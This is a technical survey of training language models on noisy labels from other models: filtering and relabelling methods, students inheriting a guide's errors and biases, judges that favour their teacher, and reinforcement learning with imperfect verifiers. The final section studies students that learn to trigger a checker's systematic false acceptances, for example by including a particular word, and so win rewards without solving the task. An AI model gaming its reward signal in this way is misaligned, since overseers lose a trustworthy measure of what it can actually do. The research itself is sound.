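Removing the guide lowered performance by 16 points, and removing either part of the selection process lowered it by even more. All three weakened versions did worse than plain BERT, so the parts' contributions are not independent and cannot simply be added up. The examples made little difference to the student, even though the guide had poor accuracy on the test questions without them.

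On 20 Newsgroups with the same noise, NoiseAL scored 82.78%, less than a percentage point above DyGen and LAFT. Yuan and colleagues used clean development data to choose which version of each model to test. A developer with only noisy labels could not do this and might get worse results.

### Rewriting whole responses

*RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) adapted filtering and relabelling to generative fine-tuning, which uses written responses. These are harder to compare than a classifier's labels, which come from a short list, because two correct responses can have different wording. The student's own base model guides the filtering and relabelling, so the method needs no stronger model.

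The guide answers each training question twice, once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and reflection. A checker compares both answers with the given response. If they are consistent, the response counts as clean.

Otherwise, the guide answers again with the three most similar clean items as examples. A reviewer, another prompt to a language model, combines this answer with the earlier reasoned one to produce a replacement. RobustFT measures the guide's uncertainty as the average of −log *p* over the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer. It keeps the half of the replacements with the lowest uncertainty and fine-tunes the student on these and the clean responses.

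Luo and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on five datasets with 30%, 50% or 70% of the training responses corrupted. The table gives the results for 30% and 70%.

| Dataset | No fine-tuning | Own answers only | Plain fine-tuning, 30% / 70% noise | RobustFT, 30% / 70% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 65.3 | 64.7 | 59.5 / 37.3 | 68.2 / 67.6 |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.7 | 82.1 | 70.7 / 47.5 | 84.9 / 84.1 |
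| PubMedQA (biomedicine) | 72.0 | 71.8 | 66.4 / 32.8 | 75.8 / 75.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 87.2 | 86.8 | 85.3 / 66.4 | 90.3 / 87.9 |
| FPB (financial sentiment) | 75.5 | 82.8 | 79.7 / 34.9 | 84.4 / 76.2 |

RobustFT's gains over plain fine-tuning were large, up to 42 points on PubMedQA with 70% noise. But a developer with data this noisy could also choose not to fine-tune. RobustFT gained 2 to 4 points over the model before fine-tuning on most datasets with 30% noise, and less with 70%.

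The column "own answers only" shows the SelfLabel baseline. Its scores do not change with the noise rate, so it presumably ignores the given labels. On financial sentiment, it beat RobustFT at both 50% and 70% noise, so discarding all the given labels would have worked better there.

RobustFT uses the model being trained to check its own training data, which limits what the model can learn. The most useful training items are those with a correct response that the model would have got wrong. On these items, the model's answers conflict with the response, so RobustFT tends to mark the response as noisy and replace it with one the model wrote. The items that pass the check are mostly ones the model can already answer, though wrong responses also pass when the model makes the same mistake.

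On MMLU with 30% noise, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.3% without the checker and to 65.7% when RobustFT kept all the rewritten responses. Both figures are close to the accuracy of the model without fine-tuning. Removing the reviewer lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The rewriting therefore seems to help only because RobustFT discards half of the rewritten responses.

Luo and colleagues designed the method for open-ended text, but the answers in these datasets are either short or chosen from a list. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the method would work on noisy essays or advice, where it is hard even to tell whether two responses agree.

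*Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) uses a language model to merge weak training examples into new instructions and responses, then refine the responses in a second round. It first excludes material such as code, tables and some mathematics, where changing the format could make a correct answer wrong.

### Training a detector on the guide's agreement

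Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025) introduced Delora, a successor to NoiseAL, in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*. Delora uses the agreement filter's decisions to train a separate detector of wrong labels instead of relying on those decisions directly.

Delora trains a detector that adds two small sets of trainable parameters to a language model. One set can change quickly at the start of training, when networks mostly fit correct labels, and the other can change more later, when they fit wrong ones. An item counts as clean if its loss is lower with the first set than with the second. To train the detector, Delora uses items on which GPT-4o agrees with the given label as clean examples, and changes labels at random to make wrong ones. GPT-4o then relabels the items that the detector rejects, using clean items as examples, and a student model learns from the combined data.

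On Trec with 40% symmetric noise, 99.3% of the labels that the detector accepted were right, and it accepted 96.4% of all the right labels. GPT-4o alone classified 71.35% of the test questions correctly. If GPT-4o's errors were independent of the noise, keeping only the labels it agreed with would give a set that is about 95% right but contains only 71% of the right labels. The detector's main advantage is therefore that it keeps right labels that the agreement filter would discard.

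*Weed Out, Then Harvest* does not report this comparison. It compares the detector with GPT-4o's direct judgment of whether each label is right. On Trec with 20% noise, only 70% of the labels that GPT-4o accepted were right, whereas accepting every label would have given 80%. A comparison with such a weak baseline is little evidence of how good the detector is.

The student, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 97.40% on Trec with 40% asymmetric noise, compared with 87.40% for plain fine-tuning. Training only on the items the detector accepted gave 91.53%, so more than half of the gain came from GPT-4o's new labels.

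Delora also did well on three datasets with naturally occurring noise.

| Dataset | Noise | Plain fine-tuning | LAFT, rerun | NoiseAL, rerun | Delora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 50.37% | 49.80 | 50.56 | 52.34 | 60.12 |
| Yorùbá | 33.28% | 67.02 | 69.13 | 72.13 | 78.56 |
| AlleNoise | 15.00% | 65.75 | 66.57 | 69.80 | 76.28 |

Gains of about 10 points are the best evidence so far that filtering and relabelling can work on natural errors. But *Weed Out, Then Harvest* does not report GPT-4o's own accuracy on these datasets, or the accuracy of a student trained only on GPT-4o's labels. So the gains might come from the detector or simply from the quality of GPT-4o's guidance.

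The scores for LAFT may also be too low. In the same reruns, LAFT scored 67.39% on SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, with 40% symmetric noise, while GPT-4o alone scored 91.51%. Keeping only the labels that GPT-4o agrees with should leave about 6% of the kept labels wrong, and plain fine-tuning reached 86.43% even with 20% wrong labels. A faithful version of LAFT with GPT-4o as its guide would probably have scored much higher than 67.39%.

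Other recent methods look for wrong labels without asking a language model about each one. *LiNC* (2026) learns a trust score for every item and gradually replaces the least trusted labels with the student's own predictions. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) deals with labels that a language model produced. It clusters them into two groups by the student's confidence and treats the more confident group as probably clean. *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors* uses a model trained on image-caption pairs to find wrong image labels.

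### Injected and natural noise on the same questions

Most of these results depend on noise that the researchers added. Yuan and colleagues tested NoiseAL on the Trec questions with injected noise and with labels from automatic rules, at nearly the same noise rate, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The last column shows how much of the gap NoiseAL closed between plain BERT and BERT trained on true labels (97.20%).

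| Noise in the training labels | Plain BERT | NoiseAL | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 40% | 87.45 | 96.40 | 92% |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 85.72 | 95.80 | 88% |
| Automatic rules, 38.56% | 67.33 | 78.84 | 39% |

Errors from the rules did far more damage than injected noise, and NoiseAL repaired less of that damage. The two versions of the dataset differ slightly in size, but this can hardly explain such a large difference. NoiseAL's weaker repair fits the earlier finding that the low-loss rule works poorly on errors made by rules. These figures do not measure how often the guide made the same mistakes as the rules, which would be a separate reason for failure.

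Yuan and colleagues also tested NoiseAL on errors by human annotators. Crowd workers had confirmed that some test items in 20 Newsgroups and IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, were mislabelled, and the researchers moved these items into the training data. NoiseAL scored 1.3 points higher than plain BERT on both datasets. But only 1.09% of the test labels in 20 Newsgroups and 3.90% in IMDB were wrong, so there was little noise to remove, and the gain on 20 Newsgroups probably has some other cause.

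### Why injected noise favours the filter

Symmetric noise is independent of the guide's errors because a random number generator chooses both the items and their new labels. The other kinds of injected noise are not much more likely to match the guide's errors. In Delora's experiments, asymmetric noise changes labels to the next class in the list. Yuan and colleagues create instance-dependent noise by replacing true labels with some of the wrong predictions of a small LSTM, an older kind of language network. These errors depend on the text, but they come from a much weaker model than the guide.

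On SemEval, the effect of filtering could depend heavily on whether GPT-4o makes the same mistakes as the annotators. The given labels are 84% right, and GPT-4o is right on 56.5% of items. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine classes, keeping only the items where GPT-4o agrees with the given label leaves about 2% of the kept labels wrong. If GPT-4o makes all of the annotators' mistakes in addition to its own, 22% of the kept labels are wrong, compared with 16% before filtering. The actual error rate is probably between 2% and 22%.

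The risk is probably greatest when an earlier language model supplied the labels, since language models tend to share errors. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compares several kinds of noise in networks of linked documents. Language models' wrong labels tended to fall in a few plausible classes, and the models trained on them handled this noise less well than uniform noise. *LiNC* warns that a model can confidently agree with a wrong label when a systematic error runs throughout a dataset, and calls for tests on real label errors.

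Nahum and colleagues fine-tuned a small pretrained model, DeBERTa, on their four datasets for checking whether a text is consistent with its source. The training labels contained natural errors. When their group of language models confidently disagreed with a label, the researchers either removed the item or flipped its label. They measured performance by the probability that DeBERTa ranks a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one.

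With a high enough confidence threshold, flipping labels and removing items both improved the student, by up to 4%, and flipping worked better. With lower thresholds, the benefits shrank or disappeared. Making the same changes to randomly chosen items did not help, so the gain came from the guides' choice of items.

This is better evidence than a test with injected noise, but it still slightly favours the guides. The test labels keep any mistake that the guides share with the original annotators, so a student that repeats the mistake is marked correct.

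### Whether the guide already knew the labels

20 Newsgroups dates from 1995 and AG News from 2005, so a language model used to filter or relabel them may have been pretrained on their texts and labels. The correct label for a newsgroup post is the name of the group where it appeared, so an ordinary archive of old posts would also contain the labels.

Nahum and colleagues argue that this kind of memory would make their own results worse, because a guide that has memorized a dataset's published labels will tend to repeat the original errors instead of detecting them. With injected noise, memorization helps the guide. The researchers treat the published labels as the truth and corrupt a copy of them, so a guide that has memorized the published labels can undo the corruption without understanding the text.

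LAFT's guide could have memorized some of the labels, though not all, since it was wrong on about a quarter of the newsgroup posts and a fifth of the news articles. A guide that had memorized 20% of the newsgroup labels and correctly classified 69% of the remaining posts would also score about 75%. Wang and colleagues did not test for memorization.

In *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, GPT-4o scored 70.51% on SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five levels of sentiment, without any training on the task. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.05% after training on the true labels. GPT-4o may be better at judging sentiment, or it may have seen the reviews and their labels during pretraining. Researchers could separate these explanations by having people label reviews written after GPT-4o's pretraining data was collected, following the same instructions. If GPT-4o does much worse on the new reviews while the trained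 Llama model does about as well as before, memorization is the more likely explanation.

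## Experiments that train a student on a language model's labels

When a language model supplies every label in the training data, there are no earlier labels to check its labels against. Researchers can still train one student on the language model's labels and another on human labels, then test both on items that people have labelled carefully.

### Names labelled by open models

In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (August 2026) used two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, to label names in four datasets. OntoNotes has 18 types of name, NoiseBench and Wikigold have four each, and BC5CDR has two, diseases and chemicals. They tried several prompts and kept three sets of labels for each dataset. They trained two much smaller models, DistilBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on each set, without using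 any clean data to choose the settings.

The table gives F1 scores on clean test sentences for XLM-RoBERTa, using the best set of labels for each dataset.

| Dataset | Student trained on clean labels | Student trained on the guide's labels | Prompting the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |

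Students trained on labels from the guide, the language model that annotated the data, scored within about three points of the guide. When trained on clean labels, the same student scored 6 to 16 points above the guide, so its small size does not explain the lower scores.

The older NoiseBench labels, which came from people, rules and other sources, had much the same effect. The nine noisy sets of labels for these sentences had F1 scores from 55 to 94, and in each case the student's F1 on the test sentences was within about five points of the F1 of its training labels. Students therefore seem to learn the errors of people and rules about as readily as those of language models.

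### Where the student's errors fall

Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik also had the guide label the test sentences. For each mistake the student made, they checked whether the guide had also made a mistake in the same place.

| Student's mistake | Guide also wrong there |
|---|---|
| Wrong boundary, such as "York" for "New York" | 81.1% |
| Missed name | 78.9% |
| Ordinary word marked as a name | 63.4% |
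| Wrong type of name | 55.1% |

They conclude that the student largely inherits the guide's missed names and boundary errors, while the student's wrong types and invented names are less closely linked to the guide's errors. The student never received the guide's labels for these sentences, so it cannot have memorised the individual mistakes.

However, the overlap does not prove that the guide's labels caused the mistakes, because some names are hard for any model. Suppose a student trained on clean labels misses 10 names, 7 of which the guide also misses. Trained on the guide's labels instead, it misses 20, 16 of which the guide also misses. The overlap is 80%, but training on the guide's labels added only 9 of the 16 shared misses. Researchers could measure how many shared misses would occur anyway by running the same check on a student trained on clean labels. The correction might be large,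 because students trained on clean labels had between a third and two-thirds as much error as those trained on the guide's labels, using 100 minus F1 as a rough measure of error.

The lower figure for wrong types is also hard to interpret. In the best OntoNotes labels, only 9% of the guide's errors were wrong types, while 31% were missed names. A student's type error therefore had fewer similar guide errors to match, whether or not the student had inherited it.

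Another of their experiments gives better evidence about cause. They trained DistilBERT on the NoiseBench sentences but left every wrong label out of the loss, which is possible only when the true labels are known. The student then came close to the F1 of one trained on clean data. The sentences were the same, so the wrong labels must have caused most of the drop in F1. When they left out only the wrong labels that differed from the student's current predictions, the student improved less. Much of the harm therefore came from wrong labels that the student had already learned to predict, and a method based on disagreement cannot find those.

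### Students that match human-trained models or beat their guide

Other studies report better results. In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) repeated 14 classification tasks from published social science studies. The data came from password-protected archives, so GPT-4 had probably not seen the labels in pretraining. For each task, they refined the prompt on 250 human-labelled texts, had GPT-4 label 1,000 more, and trained small classifiers on GPT-4's labels.

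The median F1 of students trained on GPT-4's labels was only 0.039 below that of students trained on 1,000 human labels. The gap was close to this for BERT, which scored 0.59 with GPT-4's labels and 0.62 with human ones. The medians differed by about 0.10 for DistilBERT and 0.13 for RoBERTa, two related models. Still, GPT-4's labels were much better than a small number of human ones. With 250 human labels, BERT's median F1 was 0.34.

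GPT-4 put too many texts in the category of interest, with a median precision of 0.51 and recall of 0.80. BERT trained on its labels inherited this error, with a precision of 0.50 and recall of 0.74. BERT trained on human labels had a similar F1 score, but its precision was 0.71 and its recall 0.54. The example below applies BERT's figures to 1,000 texts, of which 100 belong to the category.

| | Trained on human labels | Trained on GPT-4's labels |
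|---|---|---|
| Texts correctly placed in the category | 54 | 74 |
| Texts wrongly placed in it | 22 | 74 |
| Estimated share of the category (true share 10%) | 7.6% | 14.8% |
| F1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

A researcher who wants to find as many relevant texts as possible might prefer the student trained on GPT-4's labels, but that student would overestimate how common the category is by almost 50%.

*LLMAAA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports students that outperformed the language model that labelled their training data. ChatGPT, given 100 human-labelled examples to draw on, labelled 500 training items for BERT. In the main version, these were the items on which the student's predictions were least certain. The table gives F1 on two datasets of names and one of relations between people.

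| Dataset | Guide | Student, 100 human labels only | Student, 500 random items | Student, 500 uncertain items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes (Chinese) | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.2 | 74.0 |
| CoNLL03 (English) | 81.3 | 77.9 | 79.2 | 82.8 |
| Re-TACRED (relations) | 73.8 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 80.8 |
| Average | 75.3 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 79.2 |

On average, students beat the guide by four points when they chose the items and matched it when the items were random. The students in the last two columns also used the 100 human labels to weight their training data, so they had information beyond the guide's labels.

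Beating the guide is also weak evidence of a good student when the guide itself is poor. With GPT-3 as the guide on Chinese OntoNotes, the student scored 56.6 and the guide only 29.5. But a student trained on the 100 human labels alone scored 73.0, so GPT-3's labels made the student worse. With GPT-4 as the guide, the student outscored it by only 1.2 points.

Zhang and colleagues explain the students' success by assuming that the guide labels each item correctly with a probability above one half, so that its mistakes average out. This explanation holds only if the errors are random. It would also imply that students always beat a reasonably accurate guide, but they did so on only one of the four datasets labelled by open models.

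Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found little harm from training on a language model's labels. They trained Mistral-7B to detect responses that a source text does not support. Its F1 was 0.663 with human labels, 0.643 with a language-model judge's labels, and 0.631 when 15% of the human labels were flipped at random. This is weak evidence that the judge's errors are harmless, because the student learned the task poorly even from human labels, scoring below the F1 of 0.694 from prompting a judge directly. The noise levels are also unclear, since the paper gives a rate of 15% for all its noisy labels but an accuracy of 74.9% for the judge.

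The same experiment shows how misleading model-made test labels can be. A version of the judge prompted with a few examples had an F1 of 0.929 against the judge's own labels but 0.692 against human labels.

### Social and political bias

Language models may label political texts with a consistent slant. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six social science tasks with four kinds of prompt. Some models avoided harmful labels and others used them too often. When identifying political stance, all the models moved strong judgments towards neutral. A student trained on such labels would probably understate how extreme political texts are, but the paper did not train one.

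Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, used two small versions of Qwen2.5, with three and seven billion parameters, to label film reviews, product descriptions, political manifestos and possibly offensive tweets. They then trained RoBERTa, the student, on either these labels or the original human ones.

| Dataset | Accuracy with human labels | Accuracy with labels from the 3B model | Accuracy with labels from the 7B model |
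|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| Products | 96.3 | 66.1 | 92.7 |
| Manifestos | 83.6 | 66.0 | 71.5 |
| Tweets | 91.1 | 86.9 | 83.9 |

Training on the labeling model's output did negligible harm for film reviews but large harm for manifestos. Both the labeling model and the student did worst on rare classes. On manifestos, macro-averaged F1 fell from 79.4 to 60.6 with the larger labeling model, while accuracy fell much less. Students trained on model labels also stopped improving sooner as data was added. Lu and Smith attribute this to the labeling model's systematic errors, which more labels from the same model cannot correct.

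The students' predictions also varied between training runs. Five runs gave the same prediction for 82% of manifesto texts with human labels, compared with 30% with labels from the larger guide. Learning the guide's errors cannot alone explain this, because a student that had learned them exactly would repeat them in every run. The labels apparently also left the boundaries between classes unclear.

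*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) examines gender and cultural bias more directly by varying the share of biased examples in model-generated training data. The experiments cover ten classification and generation tasks, mostly with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. The paper reports negative effects but describes the pattern of inheritance as complex, so a developer could not easily predict the harm from the share of biased examples.

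### Judges that favour their guide

Developers often train a small judge model on the judgments of a larger one. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the small model learns to favour the larger model's own responses. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on GPT-4's choices between pairs of responses and its written reasons for those choices. Many of the pairs included a response by GPT-4.

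The main test used pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse response and another model the better one. Before training on GPT-4's verdicts, the student chose the better response in 32.2% of these pairs. After training, it did so in only 18.2%, although its accuracy on an ordinary benchmark of human preferences rose from 57.1% to 70.0%.

The researchers repeated the training with verdicts from GPT-3.5, and accuracy on the biased pairs fell to 26.9%. About five of the 14 percentage points lost with GPT-4's verdicts were therefore also lost with GPT-3.5's, and the other nine are specific to GPT-4's. Favouritism towards GPT-4 may not explain all nine. The worse responses came from prompts that asked GPT-4 for misleading, off-topic or incomplete answers, so the test also measures whether polished writing can fool a judge.

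Part of the bias seems to pass to the student through GPT-4's written reasons. When Liu and colleagues kept only the training pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same response, the student trained on GPT-4's output still scored lower on the biased pairs, at 18.0% against 23.0% for the student trained on GPT-3.5's. GPT-4's reasons often included praise for depth, citations and rich detail, which are common in its own writing.

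Biased training data can also affect a student that writes responses. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers to 50 questions, training one student on clean answers and another on answers with an added bias, such as padding or a false reference. A GPT-4o judge had given every altered answer at least 9 out of 10, so a developer who selected data by that score would have accepted them.

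The GPT-4o judge's average scores on 92 new questions were 8.86 for the student trained on clean answers, 8.46 for the student trained on biased answers and 8.06 for the model before fine-tuning. JudgeLM, a model fine-tuned for judging, scored the student trained on biased answers slightly higher, at 8.57 to 8.51. The difference also disappeared when the researchers mixed the 50 answers with 1,000 ordinary training examples. Without human scores, it is unclear which judge was right on these questions. But both judges scored the student trained on clean answers higher on two harder sets of questions with definite answers.

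### Remedies and the failures they address

The table lists six remedies with their reported gains, which are not directly comparable because the tasks and measures differ.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Error-type-aware loss | one kind of error dominates the labels | 0.8 to 2.0 F1 points |
| Iterative label refinement | a text's label differs from those of similar texts | 7.2% to 7.3% on average |
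| Estimating annotator reliability during training | some annotators are much worse than others | 2.9 accuracy points, with human crowds |
| Weighting by a small clean set | wrong labels pull the student away from known right answers | better F1 on all three datasets |
| An unrelated assistant model | a judge favours its guide's responses | accuracy on biased pairs up from 18.2% to 39.1% |
| Human labels for selected items | the guide's answer changes with the prompt | 0.5 to 10.1 accuracy points |

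**Error-type-aware loss.** Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik found that general losses for noisy labels barely helped. Their own loss ignores some of the labels that differ from the student's predictions, and it handles different kinds of disagreement separately. One version considers only words that are not labeled as names but that the student predicts are names. It splits these labels into two groups by the student's confidence in its prediction and ignores the group with lower confidence. This is the reverse of LAFT's rule, which treats high student confidence as a sign that the label is wrong.

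With DistilBERT, choosing the best version for each dataset closed only 5% to 12% of the gap between training on the guide's labels and training on clean ones. The best version usually targeted the guide's most frequent error, but a developer needs some clean labels to identify that error. Applying one rule to all disputed labels lowered F1 by about five points on BC5CDR.

**Iterative label refinement.** Ye and colleagues use similar texts to suggest better labels. They fine-tune a classifier on the guide's labels and set aside the items whose internal representations stay far from those of other items with the same label. Each text's nearest neighbours among the remaining items then vote on its label. If one label gets most of the votes, it becomes the training label. Otherwise, the method keeps several weighted candidates.

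A second model learns to recover the true label from the noisy one. It trains first on the items with a clear label, then predicts labels for the others, giving a candidate label more weight when the prediction matches it. The method outperformed five others in all the paper's experiments, which covered four language tasks and five labellers. But it relies on similar texts having mostly correct labels. If a labeller marks every post about car stereos as "electronics", similar posts will share the wrong label and reinforce the mistake.

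**Estimating annotator reliability.** REALM, the method of Ghiasvand and colleagues, learns how far to trust each annotator while it trains the student. It gives annotator *i* a reliability β*ᵢ* between 0 and 1, and models the probability of the observed label as

β*ᵢ* *p* + (1 − β*ᵢ*)/*K*,

where *p* is the student's probability for that label and *K* is the number of possible labels. The annotator either gives the answer that the student would predict or guesses at random. Training minimises −log of this quantity over both the student's parameters and the reliabilities.

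Compared with the usual loss, this loss multiplies a label's effect on the student by β*ᵢp*/(β*ᵢp* + (1 − β*ᵢ*)/*K*). If there are four possible labels (*K* = 4) and the student gives the observed one a probability of 0.05 (*p* = 0.05), the factor is 0.64 for an annotator with a reliability (β*ᵢ*) of 0.9, but 0.08 for one with a reliability of 0.3. Labels that the student considers unlikely therefore have little effect when they come from poor annotators.

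REALM's gain of 2.9 points comes from three datasets labeled by crowd workers of very uneven quality. It made almost no difference on a fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally good. Ghiasvand and colleagues did not test REALM on labels from language models. If one language model supplies all the labels, REALM learns only one reliability, so it cannot use a label's source to separate good labels from bad ones. If several language models share errors, REALM would probably treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

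They also simulated "systematic noise", in which each annotator's wrong answers are a fixed number of places from the right one. These errors depend on the annotator and the true answer, not on the text, so they don't resemble the errors of a guide that gets a particular kind of item wrong.

Liu and colleagues use an unrelated assistant model to clean GPT-4's verdicts and its reasons for them. They train a scoring model on pairs where GPT-4 and the assistant agree, then drop any pair whose scores do not clearly differ. The assistant then lists serious flaws in both responses and rewrites GPT-4's reasons to account for them.

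With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, cleaning only the verdicts raised accuracy on the biased pairs from 18.2% to 27.4%, cleaning only the reasons raised it to 33.5%, and cleaning both raised it to 39.1%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from the same company, so Qwen2.5-7B is a better test of an unrelated assistant. Cleaning both with Qwen gave 37.3%, but training on Qwen's verdicts alone gave 36.0%, so most of the improvement might come from relying less on GPT-4. The full method did better than training on Qwen's verdicts alone on five of six ordinary benchmarks. Its judges still chose the worse response in more than 60% of the biased pairs.

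### Using a small set of human labels

Human labels helped most in these experiments when they were used as examples in the annotating model's prompt. For each text to be labelled, Zhang and colleagues put the five most similar of their 100 human-labelled examples into the prompt. ChatGPT's F1 rose from 49.6 to 70.7 on Chinese OntoNotes and from 55.7 to 81.3 on CoNLL03. A current model would probably gain less, since it needs fewer examples to understand the task.

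They also used the same 100 examples to weight the guide's labels during training. At each step, the method calculates how the student's parameters would change if it learned from a particular guide-labelled item. It then checks whether that change would reduce the loss on the human-labelled examples. The weight is proportional to

max(0, *g*ᵢ · *g*_clean),

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the loss on the item and *g*_clean is the gradient on the human-labelled examples. An item that would push the student away from the human labels gets a weight of zero.

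Weighting helped on all three datasets, though it helped least on CoNLL03, where the guide was most accurate. Unlike the methods based on the student's confidence, weighting can correct a systematic error, but only if the human-labelled examples reveal it. If an error affects 2% of items, 100 random examples have a 13% chance of including none of those items.

A developer can also simply train on the human labels. On Chinese OntoNotes, adding 500 ChatGPT labels to the 100 human ones raised the score by only one point. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik cite a 2023 study, *Weaker Than You Think*, which found that a small clean set is more useful for training than for choosing between models.

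People can also relabel the items whose labels seem most likely to be wrong. Lu and Smith tried two ways of choosing these items for the seven-billion-parameter guide. The first was to choose the items with the least certain label probabilities. This did not help, and accuracy fell slightly on three of the four datasets. The second way worked much better. They prompted the guide several times with different examples and had people relabel the items on which its answer changed. Accuracy on manifestos rose from 71.5% to 81.6%, close to the 83.6% reached with only human labels. The five training runs also agreed with each other almost as well as runs trained on human labels did.

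The gain could come from choosing the right items or from having more human labels. A fair test would have people relabel the same number of randomly chosen items. This method also misses errors that a guide makes regardless of which examples it receives, so developers should include some items with stable answers in the human check.

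## Reinforcement learning experiments with an imperfect judge

When a language model labels a fixed dataset, it makes all its mistakes before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores answers the model being trained has just written, and each update changes what that model writes next. A kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts can therefore become common even if it was rare at the start.

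Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random from systematic judge errors. Random errors occur at fixed false-positive and false-negative rates throughout training, while the rates of systematic errors can change as the student learns to trigger or avoid them.

In ordinary fine-tuning, every wrong label pulls the student towards a wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) that in reinforcement learning, a wrong answer in the answer key earns a reward only if the student writes that same answer. If it never does, all its responses to the question score zero, and the student learns nothing from that question.

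### Random errors

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed every reward on a random share of the problems, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. The model scored about 5% on the MATH-500 test before training. Its best score was 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with rewards reversed on 40% of the problems. At 50%, the rewards carried no information and training failed.

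Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain for GRPO why so much noise can be harmless. A response's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of its group. Reversing every reward in the group exactly reverses each advantage *A*, so if this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

(1 − *p*)*A* − *pA* = (1 − 2*p*)*A*.

With *p* = 0.4, the factor 1 − 2*p* is 0.2, so a fifth of the signal remains and its direction is unchanged. This factor equals *J* for a judge whose two error rates are both *p*.

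Llama-3.1-8B was far less tolerant of noise than Qwen. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, its MATH-500 accuracy fell to 0%, although *J* was still 0.4, which in theory should only slow learning. They conclude that a student needs strong reasoning ability to tolerate noise, and Llama did much worse than Qwen even with clean rewards.

However, a high score on MATH-500 may not require accurate rewards. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen for using stock phrases of step-by-step reasoning, without checking its answers. It reached 70.21%, then declined as its responses grew too long to finish. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on this test from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Given the first 60% of each test problem, that model could also complete the rest for 54.6%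 of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the problems were probably in its pretraining data. If a model has already learned many of the answers, it can appear to tolerate a poor judge.

In their own experiments, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3 8B on 374 exercises from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. They scored the model by the average share of tests it passed on 90 other exercises, with a small penalty for missing code. They flipped 10% of the test results in four ways.

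| What each flip reversed | Runs | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 4 | 0.900 |
| All results for all eight responses to a prompt | 6 | 0.891 |
| One test's result for all eight responses | 2 | 0.893 |
| All results for a single response | 2 | 0.864 |
| One test's result for a single response | 2 | 0.854 |

Flips that affected single responses did more harm than flips that affected whole groups. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite. They reversed whole questions because they thought errors on single responses would only slow training.

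A simple case with right-or-wrong rewards suggests why single errors can be worse than reversing a whole group's rewards. If all eight responses to a prompt are right, a perfect judge gives them equal rewards, so nothing changes. Reversing all eight rewards also leaves them equal. But if the judge rejects just one response, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives that response a large penalty of −2.65. With a 10% error rate, the judge rejects at least one response in 57% of these groups. Groups with all responses right become more common as the student improves, so single errors add more noise.

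With whole-group flips, the average score late in training was within one percentage point of the clean result for noise rates up to 20%, about two points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40% and above. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from −2.9 to +1.8 points, so a moderate loss is still possible.

### False acceptances that a student can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues directly compared the effects of random and systematic errors in a judge's verdicts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. An exact checker graded each answer, and the researchers altered its verdicts by fixed rules to introduce errors. Each run lasted 500 steps, and at each step the model gave four responses to each of 64 new problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

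| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a harmless word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a word tied to a bad habit | 0.6 | 2.0 |
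| *Before training* | 20.6 | 16.2 |

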